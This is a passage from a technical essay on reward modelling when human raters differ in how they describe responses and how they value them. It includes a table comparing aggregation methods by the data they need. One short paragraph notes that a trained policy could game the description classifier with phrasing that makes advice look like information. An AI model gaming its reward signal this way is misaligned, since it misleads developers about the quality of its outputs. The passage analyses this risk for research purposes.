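Mistakes about descriptions can matter as much as mistakes about values. Pitis and colleagues prove that the error in a predicted score gap is at most a weighted sum of the error in the values and the error in the context probabilities. The same argument works for descriptions. Suppose a model has the right values but predicts that 80% of raters see Full as information, when only 60% do. It would score Full at 2.4 instead of 1.8 and wrongly rank it first.

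Averaging descriptions and values separately can give the wrong result when raters differ in both. Suppose the 60 who describe Full as information would value unlicensed advice at 1.5, while the 40 who describe it as advice value unlicensed advice at 0. The average value of unlicensed advice is then 0.9, so the formula gives Full 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 2.16 and ranks it ahead of Cautious. But nobody who values unlicensed advice at 1.5 describes Full that way, so Full's true average is still 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.8. To avoid this error, developers need to know how the same people both describe and value the responses.

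A policy could also exploit the classifier by learning phrases that make advice look like information, much as it can exploit a rubric. If raters choose harsh categories to justify verdicts they have already reached, the classifier will learn those verdicts as if they were descriptions.

None of the methods above has exactly this form, and there is no known direct test of it. The closest tested model, from Pitis and colleagues, uses contexts instead of descriptions and mostly synthetic data. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts scores for concepts people can understand, then combines them using weights that depend on the prompt, but it assumes one true human reward and so does not account for raters who apply the concepts differently. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) proposes breaking a preference between two objects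 into preferences about their features, which could help developers learn v, but it assumes that everyone sees the same features.

### The data each method needs

| Method | Data needed | Separates description from value? |
|---|---|---|
| Dawid and Skene | Rater IDs and several labels per item | No, it keeps one label |
| NUTMEG | The same, plus each rater's group | Only if the labels are descriptions |
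| Distributional preference learning | Ordinary comparisons | No |
| Zhang and colleagues' models | Several raters per pair, with ties and strength of preference, or scores from 1 to 5 | No |
| Fang and colleagues' anchored model | Comparisons and two quality labels per response | No |
| Rewards for each rater | Rater IDs and enough choices from each person | No |
| Rewards for a stated context | A context for each comparison, or a way to infer it | Partly, if raters differ over the context |
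| Worst-off group objectives | Known or inferred groups, on a common scale | No |
| Description-conditioned reward | A category for each judgement and a value for each category | Yes, if the verdict doesn't determine the category |

Xu and Jurgens found that researchers have modelled differences between annotators much more than ambiguity in the text or the task. Most of the methods in the table fit this pattern because they link each disagreement to a rater or group, or record only its size.

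Collecting a category for every judgement would be expensive. Developers could begin with an ordinary dataset, use a distributional model to flag responses that seem divisive, and ask raters to categorise only those. At the accuracy Zhang and colleagues report, the model would miss many divisive responses, so developers should also ask raters to categorise a random sample of the rest.
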